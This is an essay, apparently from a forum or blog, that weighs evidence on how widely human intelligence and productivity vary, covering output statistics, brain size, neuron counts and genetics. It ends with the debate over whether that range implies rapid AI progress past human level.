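
In 1957, the physicist William Shockley studied the output of researchers at his own laboratory and many others. Most had published little and a few had published an enormous amount, and the tenfold gaps that AI Impacts cites reflect this pattern. *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity* (Zener, 1968) describes a typical case from these data, in which more than a third of the professional staff had published nothing in four years and a very small fraction had written most of the papers.

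Shockley's explanation, as an ecologist retells it in *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, is that a researcher has to clear eight hurdles to publish a paper. The researcher must think of a good problem, be able to work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, know when to stop and write it up, write adequately, learn from criticism, decide to submit the paper, and persist with the changes a journal asks for. If *p*₁ is the chance of clearing the first hurdle, and so on, the rate of publication is proportional to

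*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × … × *p*₈.

Someone who is 50 percent better than average at each of the eight hurdles publishes 1.5⁸ ≈ 26 times as much as the average researcher, while someone who is 30 percent worse at each publishes 0.7⁸, or about 6 percent as much. When many independent factors multiply like this, the result has a log-normal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The result itself has a long tail of very high values.

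Wechsler's ratios can be checked against this model. Suppose each of the eight abilities has a ratio of 2.5 between the 999th person and the second. Someone who was 999th at everything would publish 2.5⁸ ≈ 1,500 times as much as someone who was second at everything, but if the abilities are independent, no such people exist. Most people are good at some hurdles and bad at others, and this partly cancels out. The spread of the logarithm grows only with the square root of the number of factors, so the ratio for the whole process is

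2.5^√8 ≈ 13.

Small differences of the kind Wechsler found are therefore enough to produce a tenfold gap in a laboratory, without anybody being ten times as good at anything. If the abilities are correlated, as mental test scores are, the ratio will be between 13 and 1,500.

Gwern similarly suggested that an output such as published papers might be the product of intelligence, ideas and work, with people differing two- or threefold in each. Gwern was puzzled that no single factor ranges from 1 to 10,000 and dominates the rest. Shockley's model doesn't explain this, since it takes the size of each factor as given.

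In this model, one serious weakness can keep a person's output near zero. A researcher with brilliant ideas who can't bring themselves to submit a paper has a *p*₇ near zero and publishes almost nothing. An AI system that did seven of the steps superbly but could not do the eighth would also produce almost nothing until developers fixed that step, and its output could then rise very quickly. A human scientist can get around a weakness more easily, because a co-author can supply the missing skill, as readers of *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot* pointed out. Such partnerships could raise some people's output far above what they would manage alone.

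### Ordinary jobs

Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990), in *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*, examined how the spread in workers' output changes with the amount of information they have to process, across a wide range of jobs. The standard deviation of output was about 19 percent of the average in simple jobs, 32 percent in jobs of medium complexity and 48 percent in complex ones. It was considerably larger in sales jobs.

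If output in a complex job followed a bell curve, a worker three SDs below average would produce minus 44 percent of the average. Some workers may have negative output, but a log-normal curve is a more sensible assumption. On that curve, the three percentages can be converted into Wechsler's ratio, which compares the 999th worker in a thousand with the second. The 999th produces about 3 times as much in a simple job, 6 times as much in a medium one and 14 times as much in a complex one. The spread in simple jobs is therefore similar to what Wechsler found for card sorting, while the spread in complex jobs is closer to what Shockley found in laboratories.

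These figures understate the differences in the whole population, because employers reject many applicants and dismiss some of the people they hire, so the weakest potential workers are missing. But some of the spread may come from effort. Schmidt and Hunter concluded in 1983 that output varies less among workers paid per item than among workers paid by the hour. *Between-Worker Variability in Output under Piece-Rate versus Hourly Pay Systems* (Judiesch and Schmidt, 2000) re-examined that conclusion.

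The most famous claim of this kind is that some programmers are ten times as productive as others. AI Impacts repeats it but warns that it is debated. The claim goes back to 1968, when Harold Sackman and two colleagues gave 12 experienced programmers the same tasks, mainly to test whether people work better at a terminal or by handing in programs and waiting for the results. On one task, the slowest programmer took 28 times as long as the fastest to find and fix the errors. Researchers who later re-analyzed the data objected that this ratio compares people who were working under different conditions. It also depends heavily on who happened to be in the study, because it uses only the two most extreme results out of 12.

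Much of this dispute is about which programmers to compare. If output varies as much among programmers as Hunter and colleagues found it does in complex jobs, the second-best of a thousand programmers produces 14 times as much as the second-worst, but a typical programmer in the best quarter produces only about three times as much as a typical one in the worst quarter. Claims that programmers differ tenfold and claims that they differ threefold could therefore both be true of the same thousand people.

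### Counting stars

Psychologists who study work have usually assumed that performance follows a bell curve. O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, argued that it follows a power law, a curve with a much longer tail, on which extreme performers are common enough to do a large share of the work. They collected 198 samples with 633,263 people, including researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. They left out people whose performance was known only from a supervisor's ratings, because companies often tell supervisors to spread their ratings along a bell curve however the employees performed.

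They fitted both curves to every sample and measured how badly each one matched the data. For some groups, they also worked out how many people a bell curve would put more than three SDs above the average, and compared this with the actual number:

| Group | People | Threshold | Bell curve predicts | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agricultural researchers | 25,006 | 10 or more articles in leading journals, 2000 to mid-2009 | 35 | 460 |
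| Grammy nominees | 3,313 | more than 10 nominations | 5 | 64 |
| Members of the US House of Representatives | 8,976 | more than 13 terms | 13 | 173 |

The power law fitted better than the bell curve in all 54 research fields, in all 42 groups of entertainers and in 31 of the 42 groups of politicians.

However, O'Boyle and Aguinis compared the power law only with a bell curve, which fits this kind of data badly. The agricultural researchers published 1.91 articles each on average, with an SD of 2.54, and a bell curve with those values predicts that 23 percent of them published a negative number of articles. The power law's better fit shows that the data are lopsided, which a log-normal curve would also explain.

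The sample also includes only researchers who had published at least one article in one of the five leading journals of their field. It leaves out people who tried and failed to do so, and everyone who never tried. Every co-author got full credit for an article, so the head of a large laboratory could get credit for the work of many people. Some of the other measures depend on the length of a career as much as on skill. One of them counts the fielding errors baseball players made in their careers, and a bad player doesn't keep his place long enough to make many.

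Luck alone can't explain the 460 agricultural researchers who reached ten articles. If all 25,006 had been equally productive and their articles had come at random, probably none would have reached ten. But success can build on itself, because a researcher with several good papers finds it easier to get money and students for the next one. Suppose that all the researchers are equally able, and that each enters at a random point in the period with one article and then publishes at a rate proportional to the number already published. With the average fixed at 1.91 articles, about 150 of these equally able researchers would reach ten, a third of the real number.

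The other two thirds point to lasting differences between people. These could be differences in ability, but also in training, research time or laboratory size, and article counts don't show which.

### Problems that almost nobody can solve

Wechsler thought that people of genius have only slightly more capacity than other very able people, and that this slight difference leads to a vast difference in what they produce. Stephenson thought this was an inadequate account of genius. But there is a simple way for a slight difference in capacity to have that effect.

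Someone with half the strength of another person can carry half as much water to a fire, and all of it helps. But a mediocre physicist can't contribute a proportionate share of discoveries, because anything they could find out is probably in the textbooks already. Only the open problems remain, and there a slight advantage over everyone else can lead to several discoveries.

We can put numbers on this with Ben and Anna, the two physicists. Suppose the quality of Ben's work varies from one attempt to the next and follows a bell curve. Anna's work varies just as much, but on average it is one SD better. An attempt succeeds if its quality reaches the standard that the problem requires:

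| Standard the problem requires | Ben succeeds | Anna succeeds | Anna's successes per success of Ben's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 SDs below Ben's average | 97.7% | 99.9% | 1.02 |
| Ben's average | 50% | 84% | 1.7 |
| 2 SDs above | 2.3% | 16% | 7 |
| 4 SDs above | 0.003% | 0.13% | 43 |

Anna's advantage is the same in every row. On routine work a manager could hardly tell the two apart, but on the hardest problems Anna seems far more capable. As physicists solve the easier problems and only harder ones remain, the gap between the two in discoveries grows, even though neither has changed. If output works like this, a machine slightly better than the best physicists could outperform them by as much as they outperform everyone else.

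The Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, shows the effect at the lower end. AI Impacts notes that in one year a third of the entrants scored zero, while someone scored 100. The entrants who scored zero could surely do some mathematics, since they chose to enter, but the questions were too hard to measure what they could do.

The size of the leads depends on how often people get very lucky. If luck follows a bell curve, extreme luck is so rare that ability largely determines who solves the hardest problems. Rasch's model makes extreme luck more common, so the same difference between Ben and Anna would never make her more than about six times as successful, however hard the problem. The threshold model therefore explains a hundredfold gap between two nearly equal scientists only if unusually good work rarely happens by accident.

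Success in science probably often depends on accidents. If a dozen evenly matched scientists each choose a different approach and only one approach works, one of them will become famous for reasons that have little to do with ability. It also matters when a scientist is born. Einstein worked when physics had large problems that were ready to be solved, and a person with the same brain in 1500 could not have found general relativity.

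People's skills can also differ in kind. Richard Feynman was known for solving integrals that people at MIT and Princeton couldn't. He said this was only because he had learned an unusual method from a book, and the integrals reached him after the others had tried all their own methods. In a field where the easy problems have been solved, knowing one extra technique can make someone seem much more intelligent.

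Counting discoveries also exaggerates what a scientist contributed, because the first person to publish gets nearly all the credit even if a rival was only weeks behind. Rewards in sport and music are even more unequal, since most people would rather watch the best player than the three-hundredth. But it is harder to believe that others would soon have made all the discoveries of someone like von Neumann, who did important work in many fields.

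Shockley's multiplication and the thresholds both predict that people will differ more in complex work than in simple work. Hunter and colleagues found that they do, so we can't use their figures to determine which explanation is correct. This matters little for how wide the human range is, because under either explanation a narrow range of abilities can produce a wide range of results.

### How much is training?

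Most people a thousand years ago could neither write nor do arithmetic, and most people today can do both. This change required schools but not better brains. Practice can also change one person's performance by more than the whole of Wechsler's range. Few untrained people have a digit span far from the usual seven, but memory specialists train themselves to repeat hundreds of digits, a gain of thirtyfold or more.

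Wechsler's title makes this easy to overlook, because he used "capacity" to mean ability. The page *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity*, from the project Genetics and Human Agency, illustrates the difference with a car boot, whose capacity is how much luggage it could hold, however many suitcases are in it today. A test measures what a person can do now, which corresponds to the suitcases already in the boot. A score may suggest how much more the person could learn, but doesn't measure it.

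Selection has the opposite effect, because it hides differences in ability. If a laboratory hires only people with IQs above 130, the SD of IQ among those eligible is about 5 points, a third of the usual 15. Suppose its best researcher produces ten times as much as its worst, and that IQ causes the whole gap, with each extra point multiplying output by the same amount. In the general population, where the spread is three times as wide, the gap would then be 10³, or a thousandfold. If IQ causes only half the gap on a logarithmic scale, the part of the population's gap due to IQ is about thirtyfold. If it causes a tenth, that part is only twofold, which is close to Wechsler's figures. The productivity figures are consistent with all three cases, so they set no useful limit on how much ability matters.

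A better way to separate ability from training is to give everybody a new task and count the trials they need to learn it. An experiment from the 1960s did this with the oddity problem, in which the learner sees several objects and must pick the one that is different. Monkeys needed 1,470 trials to learn it, chimpanzees 1,310, and children aged four to six 760. The best human figure was 138. This evidence is unusual because it puts people and animals on one scale with real units and a true zero.

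A forum member who described the experiment compared the gaps by subtraction. The children needed 622 more trials than the best humans, and the monkeys needed 710 more than the children, so the human range covers 47 percent of the span from the monkeys to the best humans. If we treat each halving of the number of trials needed as an equal step, the human range covers 72 percent of the span. If we measure learning speed instead, the monkeys learn 0.7 such tasks per thousand trials, the children 1.3 and the best humans 7.2, and the human range covers 90 percent.

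On any of these measures, the human range is far wider than in Yudkowsky's drawing, where the village idiot and Einstein are almost at the same point. The chimps are much closer to the monkeys than to the children.

The main weakness of this comparison is that it uses five-year-olds to represent the least able people, when most of them would presumably have learned the task much faster at twenty. Adults who learn slowly would be a fairer lower end for the range. If they needed 300 trials, for example, the human range would shrink from 47 to 12 percent of the span measured in trials, and from 90 to 60 percent measured in learning speed. The comparison also relies on one experiment with one puzzle, and a monkey may need many of its trials to work out what the experimenter wants, which the best human learners can probably guess.

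## How much human brains and genes differ

Yudkowsky and AI Impacts disagree about the human range, but both start from the premise that human brains are nearly identical. The premise holds up well for DNA, since any two people are much closer genetically to each other than to a chimp. It holds up less well for brain size and the number of brain cells, which can differ about twofold between healthy adults. But differences in brain size are associated with only small differences in test scores.

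### Bigger brains score slightly higher

Before brain scanners existed, researchers had to estimate the size of a living person's brain from the outside of the head. *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes* reports that these estimates had a correlation of about 0.19 with intelligence, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that one measurement predicts the other exactly. Squaring the correlation shows that estimated brain size accounts for less than 4 percent of the variance in intelligence.

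Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) measured brain volume much more accurately. The first MRI report on healthy men found a correlation of 0.51 between brain volume and IQ, which corresponds to about a quarter of the variance, but most later studies found far less. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined 86 studies with more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24, or about 6 percent of the variance. Early results on a new question are often too high, and Pietschnig and colleagues also found signs that researchers had reported strong correlations more readily than weak ones.

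The estimated correlation between brain volume and intelligence also depends on which studies researchers combine and how. Earlier estimates were 0.33 in 2005 and 0.24 in 2015. Other researchers then re-analysed about a fifth of the 2015 data, got 0.31, and argued that the true figure for the best intelligence tests was about 0.40. Pietschnig and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation under a large number of reasonable choices. The results ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, and three quarters were no higher than 0.26.

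Cox, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, avoided the problem of combining small samples by using one large one. Of the volunteers, who were aged 44 to 81 and came from a British health study, 18,426 had a brain scan and at least one test result. The researchers estimated g from four tests and found a correlation of 0.276 with total brain volume, or 7.6 percent of the variance. Moodie, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Brain maps of general cognitive functioning*, analysed 38,379 people and found an association of 0.18 between g and the volume of the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. That is about 3 percent of the variance. The cortex's area was more strongly associated with g than its thickness was.

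Brain volume is a very weak predictor of IQ. With a correlation of 0.24, someone whose brain is one SD larger than average scores 3.6 IQ points higher on average. If you guess a stranger's IQ, your typical error is 15 points, and knowing the stranger's brain volume reduces it to 14.6.

Brain volume alone can't explain differences in intelligence. Men's brains are larger than women's by about 1.4 SDs, which by the same calculation should give men a lead of 5 IQ points, but the sexes have nearly the same average intelligence. According to *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, other aspects of the brain's structure, function and connections probably compensate.

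Some of the correlation may also reflect ageing. Cox and colleagues combined several measures of grey and white matter, which accounted for 5.4 percent of the variance in g among middle-aged people and 13.6 percent among older ones. Moodie and colleagues found that the parts of the cortex with the strongest links to g are also the ones that shrink most with age. Both teams corrected for age, but people's brains can deteriorate by different amounts by the same age. This would make the correlation between brain structure and g stronger in a sample of 70-year-olds than it was when they were 20.

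### Alexander's comparison with chimps

Alexander's rough claim on Slate Star Codex is that the largest and smallest human brains differ in size by about as much as the smallest human brain and a chimp's. He based this on a sample of only 46 men, whose brains differed by up to 450 cubic centimetres.

Among 20,327 people in the UK Biobank, the average brain volume was 1,168 cubic centimetres and the SD was 111. The SD for men alone should be about 90, because part of the spread comes from the difference between the sexes. In a random sample of 46 people, the largest and smallest values usually lie about 4.4 SDs apart, which is about 400 cubic centimetres for men, so Alexander's 450 is unremarkable.

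But the gap between the largest and smallest brain grows with sample size. If volumes follow a bell curve, about one person in 740 has a brain smaller than 835 cubic centimetres, three SDs below the average, and as many have one larger than 1,501. Brains of these two sizes differ by 666 cubic centimetres, while the smaller is only 335 to 560 larger than a chimp's. So in a large sample Alexander's claim is true, and even an understatement. If we compare ratios instead, the larger human brain is 1.8 times the size of the smaller one, and the smaller one is 1.7 to 3 times the size of a chimp's.

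A comparison of averages doesn't depend on the size of the sample. If we take the middle of Alexander's range for chimps, about 390 cubic centimetres, the average human brain is three times as large as a chimp's, a gap of about seven human standard deviations.

Volume doesn't measure intelligence, so this doesn't show that the range of intelligence is wide. The person with 835 cubic centimetres is halfway between the average person and the largest chimp. From the correlation that Cox and colleagues found, we would expect this person to have an IQ of about 88, and a fifth of the population scores lower than that. If we extend the same relationship down to the chimp's 390 cubic centimetres, we get an IQ of about 71, but adults with an IQ of 71 can talk and most of them can read. So whatever varies with brain volume among humans can't explain most of the difference in intelligence between us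 and chimps.

### Counting neurons

Neurons do the brain's computing, so their number might be a better measure than volume. To count them, anatomists examine small samples of a dead person's brain under a microscope and scale up. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* (Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius, 2014) describes such counts for 94 healthy Danes aged 18 to 93. The number of neurons in the neocortex, which makes up nearly all of the cortex, ranged from 14.7 billion to 32 billion, a factor of 2.2. Men averaged 23 billion and women 19 billion. Body size made no difference. Age explains little of the range, because people lose only about a tenth of these neurons between 18 and 93.

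A chimp has about 8 billion neurons in its cortex, and a gorilla or orangutan about 9 billion, according to *The elephant brain in numbers*. The gap between the highest and lowest Danish counts is larger than the gap between the lowest Danish count and the chimp's, both in number of neurons and as a ratio.

However, the counts depend heavily on how researchers make them. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies of the human cortex with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons. The populations studied can't really differ that much on average, so most of the disagreement must come from the methods and the choice of brains. In the study with the lowest counts, some people had only 7.2 billion cortical neurons, fewer than the estimate for a chimp, but this isn't good evidence that humans and chimps overlap because the counts come from different laboratories. Within each of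 the three studies, though, the person with the most neurons had at least twice as many as the person with the fewest.

We know even less about the brain as a whole. The popular figure of 86 billion neurons comes from the brains of four men. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, found only one other study that used the same method, on five elderly women. The women averaged 67 billion neurons, and the nine people ranged from about 62 to 95 billion. Among the women, the lightest brain weighed 1,014 grams and had 72 billion neurons, while a brain of 1,386 grams had only 62 billion. Five brains are too few to show that weight doesn't matter, but they are enough to make us doubt that weight is a good substitute for counting neurons.

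Since researchers can only count neurons this way after death, hardly anyone has both a neuron count and an IQ score. Comparisons between species suggest that we couldn't infer much about intelligence from the count alone. By the Danish group's methods, a harbour porpoise has about 15 billion neurons in its neocortex, slightly more than the Dane with the fewest in the group's human sample.

The structure of brain cells may matter more than their number. Since the 1830s, anatomists in Europe and Russia have collected the brains of eminent scientists and artists to explain exceptional talent, but *Genes, Cells and Brain Areas of Intelligence* reports that these early attempts did not reveal much. Einstein's brain weighed about 1,230 grams when he died at 76, less than the average man's 1,400.

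More recently, Dutch researchers studied dendrites, the branches on which neurons receive signals, in living neurons from healthy tissue that surgeons had removed to reach diseased tissue underneath. Patients with higher IQs tended to have neurons with larger dendrites that were better at sustaining fast firing. But the sample was small, and everyone in it needed brain surgery. Cox and colleagues cite evidence from scans that people with sparser and better-organised dendrites may score higher. Larger dendrites are not obviously sparser, and nobody has shown how the two results fit together. In both cases, people differ in the degree of a feature that everybody has, as Yudkowsky's comparison to engine tweaks would suggest.

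### How far away are chimps?

People often say that humans and chimps share 98 or 99 percent of their DNA. *MUMmer4*, a paper on a program for comparing genomes, gives 98.07 percent, and the original 2005 chimp genome paper implied 98.77 percent. These figures apply only to stretches of DNA that line up between the two species. In the *MUMmer4* comparison, 2.78 billion letters lined up, about 90 percent of the human genome.

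Two people differ at roughly one DNA letter in a thousand. Human and chimp DNA therefore differ 12 to 19 times as much as the DNA of two people, even if we count only the stretches that line up. This is the best support for the claim that the village idiot and Einstein are much closer in design to each other than to a chimp. But most of the differences between humans and chimps have no effect and have simply accumulated since the two lineages split, about 7 million years ago according to *The complete sequence and comparative analysis of ape sex chromosomes*.

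Until recently, researchers couldn't read the parts of the genome where the same sequences repeat many times. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) filled in most of these gaps for chimps, bonobos, gorillas, two species of orangutan and the siamang, a kind of gibbon. The team read 215 chromosomes from end to end with less than one error per 2.7 million letters. The added regions include families of new genes that arose when stretches of DNA were duplicated in only one lineage.

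Such copying produced some genes that only humans have. One of them, ARHGAP11B, is a partial copy of an older gene that arose after our lineage split from the chimps'. It makes the cells that produce neurons multiply more before birth. When researchers put it into marmoset fetuses, the monkeys' cortex grew larger and more folded. The gene fits Yudkowsky's picture of evolution in layers, because people everywhere have it and chimps lack it.

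To find more such changes, researchers need to know which differences from chimps all humans share and which belong only to the person whose genome they sequenced. *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes* describes a comparison of 20 complete genomes, eight of them human, that can distinguish the two.

Much of the increase in brain size during human evolution may have needed little redesign. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* describes experiments with organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells. One stage of division in the cells that produce neurons lasted 17.5 hours in human tissue and 12.8 hours in chimp tissue. The paper suggests that in humans these cells go through extra rounds of division early on, before they start to make neurons. Each extra round would double the number of these cells. The human cortex has perhaps two to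 three times as many neurons as a chimp's, so one or two extra rounds would be enough to produce the difference.

However, human brains differ from chimp brains in their proportions as well as size. *Enlargement of the human prefrontal cortex and brain mentalizing network* reports that parts of the frontal, parietal and temporal lobes take up a larger share of the whole brain in humans than in chimps or macaques. Chimps are in between humans and macaques, so the human brain seems to continue a trend that was already under way.

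If a few genes can triple the size of a brain, then the number of DNA differences is a poor guide to the size of their effects. This weakens the argument that similar genes imply similar minds, whether we are comparing humans with chimps or one person with another.

### Thousands of tiny differences

Most genetic differences between people with high and low test scores have tiny individual effects. The study of 300,486 people discussed earlier identified 148 places in the genome that correlate with general cognitive ability, and there are certainly many more. Some of the genes involved also affect brain volume.

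In a simplified model, 10,000 places in the genome affect IQ, each place has a "plus" and a "minus" version that are equally common, and everyone has two copies of each place. If genes account for half of the variance in IQ, each plus version adds about 0.15 points. The average person has 10,000 plus versions out of a possible 20,000, with an SD of 71. Someone whose genes put them three SDs above average, or 32 IQ points, has about 10,212. That is 2 percent more than average, and all of these versions are common in the population.

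In this model, someone with all 20,000 plus versions would be 141 SDs above the average. Alexander mentions a similar calculation by the physicist Stephen Hsu, who concluded that genetic engineering could in theory create people "a hundred standard deviations above average". Alexander thinks that sounds absurd, but he argues that if evolution had done something similar to chimps, the human range might have room to be very wide.

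The prediction assumes that the genetic effects keep adding up far outside the range where anyone has measured them. Height also depends on thousands of small genetic differences. If its SD is about 7 centimetres, the same reasoning would predict people ten metres taller than average, whose bones would break under their own weight. The model works well for the current range of people, but it doesn't show where the additions stop helping.

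Geneticists can add up the estimated effects of a person's genetic variants to get a polygenic score. By the early 2020s, the best published polygenic scores accounted for up to about a tenth of the variance in test scores among unrelated people. Part of this comes from the environment, because parents who pass on many variants linked to higher test scores may also provide more books or live near better schools.

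Comparing siblings removes most of this problem, because they share a home and each child gets a random half of each parent's genes. In these comparisons, the estimated effects of genes on years of schooling shrink by about half. The effects on test scores shrink less, which suggests that much of the link between genes and scores is causal.

How much of the variation is genetic remains in dispute. Heritability is the share of the variance in a population that comes from genetic differences. The traditional way to estimate it is to compare identical twins, who have the same DNA, with fraternal twins, who on average share half of the DNA that varies between people. If the IQs of identical twins correlate at 0.80 and those of fraternal twins at 0.50, the simplest formula gives a heritability of

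2 × (0.80 − 0.50) = 0.60.

Twin studies of adults usually attribute 50 percent or more of the variation in intelligence to genetic differences. Methods that use only common variants in the DNA of unrelated people tend to give about 20 to 25 percent. Some researchers think the gap comes mostly from rare variants, which these methods can't detect. Others think twin studies overestimate the genetic share, for example because people treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins.

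The dispute matters for the human range because a lower figure would mean that less of the gap between people comes from genetic differences and more comes from how their brains developed and what they learned. The genetic distance between the village idiot and Einstein would then be even less informative about the gap in their abilities.

### Why harmful mutations don't disappear

Even if higher intelligence helped our ancestors have more children, evolution can't remove all the gene variants that lower it, because new ones keep appearing. Grace and AI Impacts use the remaining variants, called mutational load, to explain why people differ in intelligence.

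Take a single gene. In each generation, mutations damage a fraction *μ* of its healthy copies. Selection works in the opposite direction, because people who carry a damaged copy have slightly fewer children, by a fraction *s*. If *q* is the share of copies that are damaged, selection removes about *s* × *q* of all copies per generation. When damaged copies are rare, selection removes fewer than mutation adds, so they become more common. This continues until the two are equal, at *s* × *q* = *μ*, or

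*q* = *μ* / *s*.

Suppose mutations damage 1 in 100,000 copies of a gene each generation, and people have 1 percent fewer children for each damaged copy they carry. One copy in 1,000 will then be damaged at any time. If 10,000 genes that affect the brain follow this pattern, each person has 20,000 copies of them, of which 20 are damaged on average. Each generation, a child gets an average of 0.2 new damaged copies and selection removes 1 percent of the existing 20, or 0.2, so the average stays at 20.

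People have 20 damaged copies on average, but the number varies with an SD of √20, or about 4.5, because chance decides which copies a child inherits. If each damaged copy lowers IQ by 1.5 points, this variation alone produces an SD of 6.7 IQ points and accounts for a fifth of the total variance. The average person would score 30 points lower than somebody with no damaged copies. If selection were half as strong, people would have 40 damaged copies on average and the SD would be 9.5 points.

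AI Impacts points out that the balance depends only on the mutation rate, the strength of selection and the harm an average mutation does. The formula doesn't include how hard it was for evolution to build the brain, or how hard it would be to improve it. So ability would vary whether improving a brain is easy or nearly impossible. Grace allows one exception. The spread in ability would give some information about how hard it is to design a slightly better brain if that difficulty were closely related to the harm from a typical mutation.

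This shows only that mutational load could produce a wide range. Some rare mutations do have large effects. People who lack a particular stretch of chromosome 22 have an average IQ of about 70, some 30 points below the general average. In about nine in ten cases, neither parent has the mutation, as the formula predicts when carriers have very few children.

But this deletion is so rare that it contributes almost nothing to the spread. If one person in 4,000 has it and each loses 30 points, it adds 30² / 4,000 ≈ 0.2 to an IQ variance of 225, or about 0.1 percent. Milder damage is more common. Among hundreds of thousands of UK Biobank volunteers, people with more rare variants that disable important genes scored somewhat lower on average. But for a typical trait, rare variants that damage proteins account for only about 1 percent of the variance.

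That figure is probably too low for intelligence, because people with severe impairments rarely volunteer for such studies. It also leaves out mildly harmful variants in the noncoding DNA that makes up most of the genome, and variants so slightly harmful that they have become fairly common. Geneticists don't agree on how much these contribute. My example with a fifth of the variance is therefore possible, but the damage researchers have measured is much smaller.

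## Whether a small design difference means fast progress

Healthy people's brains differ in size, cell numbers and thousands of small genetic variants, but they all follow one design. On the narrow view, engineers who can build a mind like the least able person's should therefore soon be able to build one like Einstein's. In 2015 Grace accepted that human brains share one design but denied that this implies such fast progress.

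### The yard of rocket cars

Grace asks us to imagine a yard of rocket cars that look almost the same, though some reach a few hundred miles per hour and others barely get above a crawl. The owner is also building a car from scratch, which is still slower than the slowest of them. Because the rocket cars are so alike, the owner expects the home-made car to be going very fast soon after it reaches two miles per hour.

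Two cars can both go two miles per hour while one is much closer to going three hundred, which the owner overlooks. A rocket car with a broken fuel tank already contains almost all the design work a fast car needs, so a mechanic could fix it in an afternoon. The home-made car contains hardly any of that work and might need two more centuries. In Grace's view, the smartest people may likewise be better copies of the human design, not better designs. A severely impaired person has nearly everything that goes into a brilliant mind, while a robot that performs equally badly may have almost none of it.

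Grace then applies the narrow argument to an extreme case, the brain of a dead person, which can closely resemble the brain of a living one. If similar designs were always a short engineering step apart, a machine that matched a dead person should soon have matched a living one. Machines passed the dead person's level long ago, and nobody took that as a sign that they would soon overtake living people.

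The corpse example shows that similarity between two brains is not enough to establish that progress from one to the other would be fast, even though no one on the narrow side thinks the village idiot is like a corpse. The argument also needs a premise about the machine. If an AI performs like a weak human because it has the human design and runs it badly, it may cross the rest of the human range quickly. If it gets the same results in some other way, we can't infer anything about its further progress from the similarity of human brains.

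Grace's reply still holds if harmful mutations explain only a little of the variation between people. The slow cars might have a thousand slightly loose bolts instead of one broken tank. Those would take longer to fix, but every car would still have the same design.

Large differences between similar brains could still be weak evidence that minds are easy to improve. Grace accepts this, and says the strength of the evidence depends on how likely such differences would be even if minds were hard to improve. Suppose people are certain to differ widely if minds are easy to improve, and there is a 50 percent chance that mutations alone would make them differ as widely if minds are hard to improve. Someone who began by thinking the two cases equally likely should then put the odds at two to one that minds are easy to improve. If mutations had only a 10 percent chance of producing the spread, the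 odds would be ten to one. Grace thinks the chance that mutations would produce the spread shouldn't be very low, so seeing it should make us only a little more confident that minds are easy to improve.

We could draw a stronger conclusion if we knew where the differences come from. AI Impacts gives two examples. If human intelligence were rising quickly because new brain features were spreading, good new features would seem easy to find. If people became much smarter by spending more energy on thinking, we could expect large gains from scaling up a machine.

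### Turning up the inputs

The narrow side's best answer starts from that second example. A developer with a working AI design can give it more computing power, data and training. If clever people are clever partly because they have more of some ingredient, a developer can supply more of it than any person has ever had.

In a 2013 comment on the economics blog Econlib, a commenter named Carl argued that developers could get past the human range just by adjusting quantities that already vary among humans, without any new architecture. Carl said that intelligence varies with brain size and with the number of neurons devoted to a task, and that ten times as many neurons would be far outside the range of people alive today. Carl also said that nobody has all the gene variants that raise intelligence, so a person who did would be well beyond the smartest person ever observed.

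Grace's rough calculation for a doubled brain can be extended to one ten times as large. With newer figures for the spread of brain volume (9.5 percent of the average) and its correlation with IQ (0.24), a tenfold increase corresponds to about 24 SDs of brain size and 5.8 SDs of intelligence. That is 87 IQ points, nearly the distance from an IQ of 55 to one of 145. But this estimate extrapolates even further beyond any measured brain than Grace's did. It also applies only to a builder who already has the human design, since brain size can't explain most of the gap between people and chimps.

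The forum post *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* argues that small changes in the brain's "hyperparameters" (settings such as size, which an AI developer would fix before training) can make a person much more intelligent. It adds that doubling the compute used to train an AI intuitively ought to be a bigger change than these. The comparison is hard to check because nobody knows which settings differ between an average person and a genius, or which AI settings correspond to them.

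In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky argued from the growth of our ancestors' brains that better algorithms had made additional brain tissue more valuable, and that the returns on more thinking were not falling steeply. The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same thinking on 19 percent. If more thinking were of little use to the animal, or more neurons added little thinking, evolution should then favor a smaller brain, but our ancestors' brains grew.

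He admits that this is almost no evidence of how much intelligence each extra neuron added. The growth in brain size also seems to have stopped. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do, and some people today have larger heads than average without having harmed their mothers at birth, so there has probably been no strong recent selection pressure for bigger brains.

Yudkowsky also raised the possibility that a design already able to improve itself might start improving very fast just because somebody ran it on far more hardware. He uses the first nuclear reactor to illustrate how sharp such a threshold can be. In December 1942 the physicist Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago stacked uranium until each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. If that number had been about 0.6 percent higher, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of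 a second. Yudkowsky says he sees very little way to estimate how likely the AI version is.

The main objection in AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) is that developers would pursue cheap gains from scale long before AI reached the human range. If more hardware brought outsized gains, the first system to match a weak human would probably already be running on an enormous amount of it, because its developers would have had no reason to wait. They could then move through the rest of the range only as fast as they could buy or build more. A sudden jump would require a new opportunity to appear suddenly, such as an algorithm that uses hardware much better than earlier ones.

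### How close were the apes?

As evidence that such opportunities exist, Yudkowsky cites the short time evolution took to get from apes to humans. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, answered him in the 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", which Ngo quotes at length and examines in the forum post *Continuing the takeoffs debate*.

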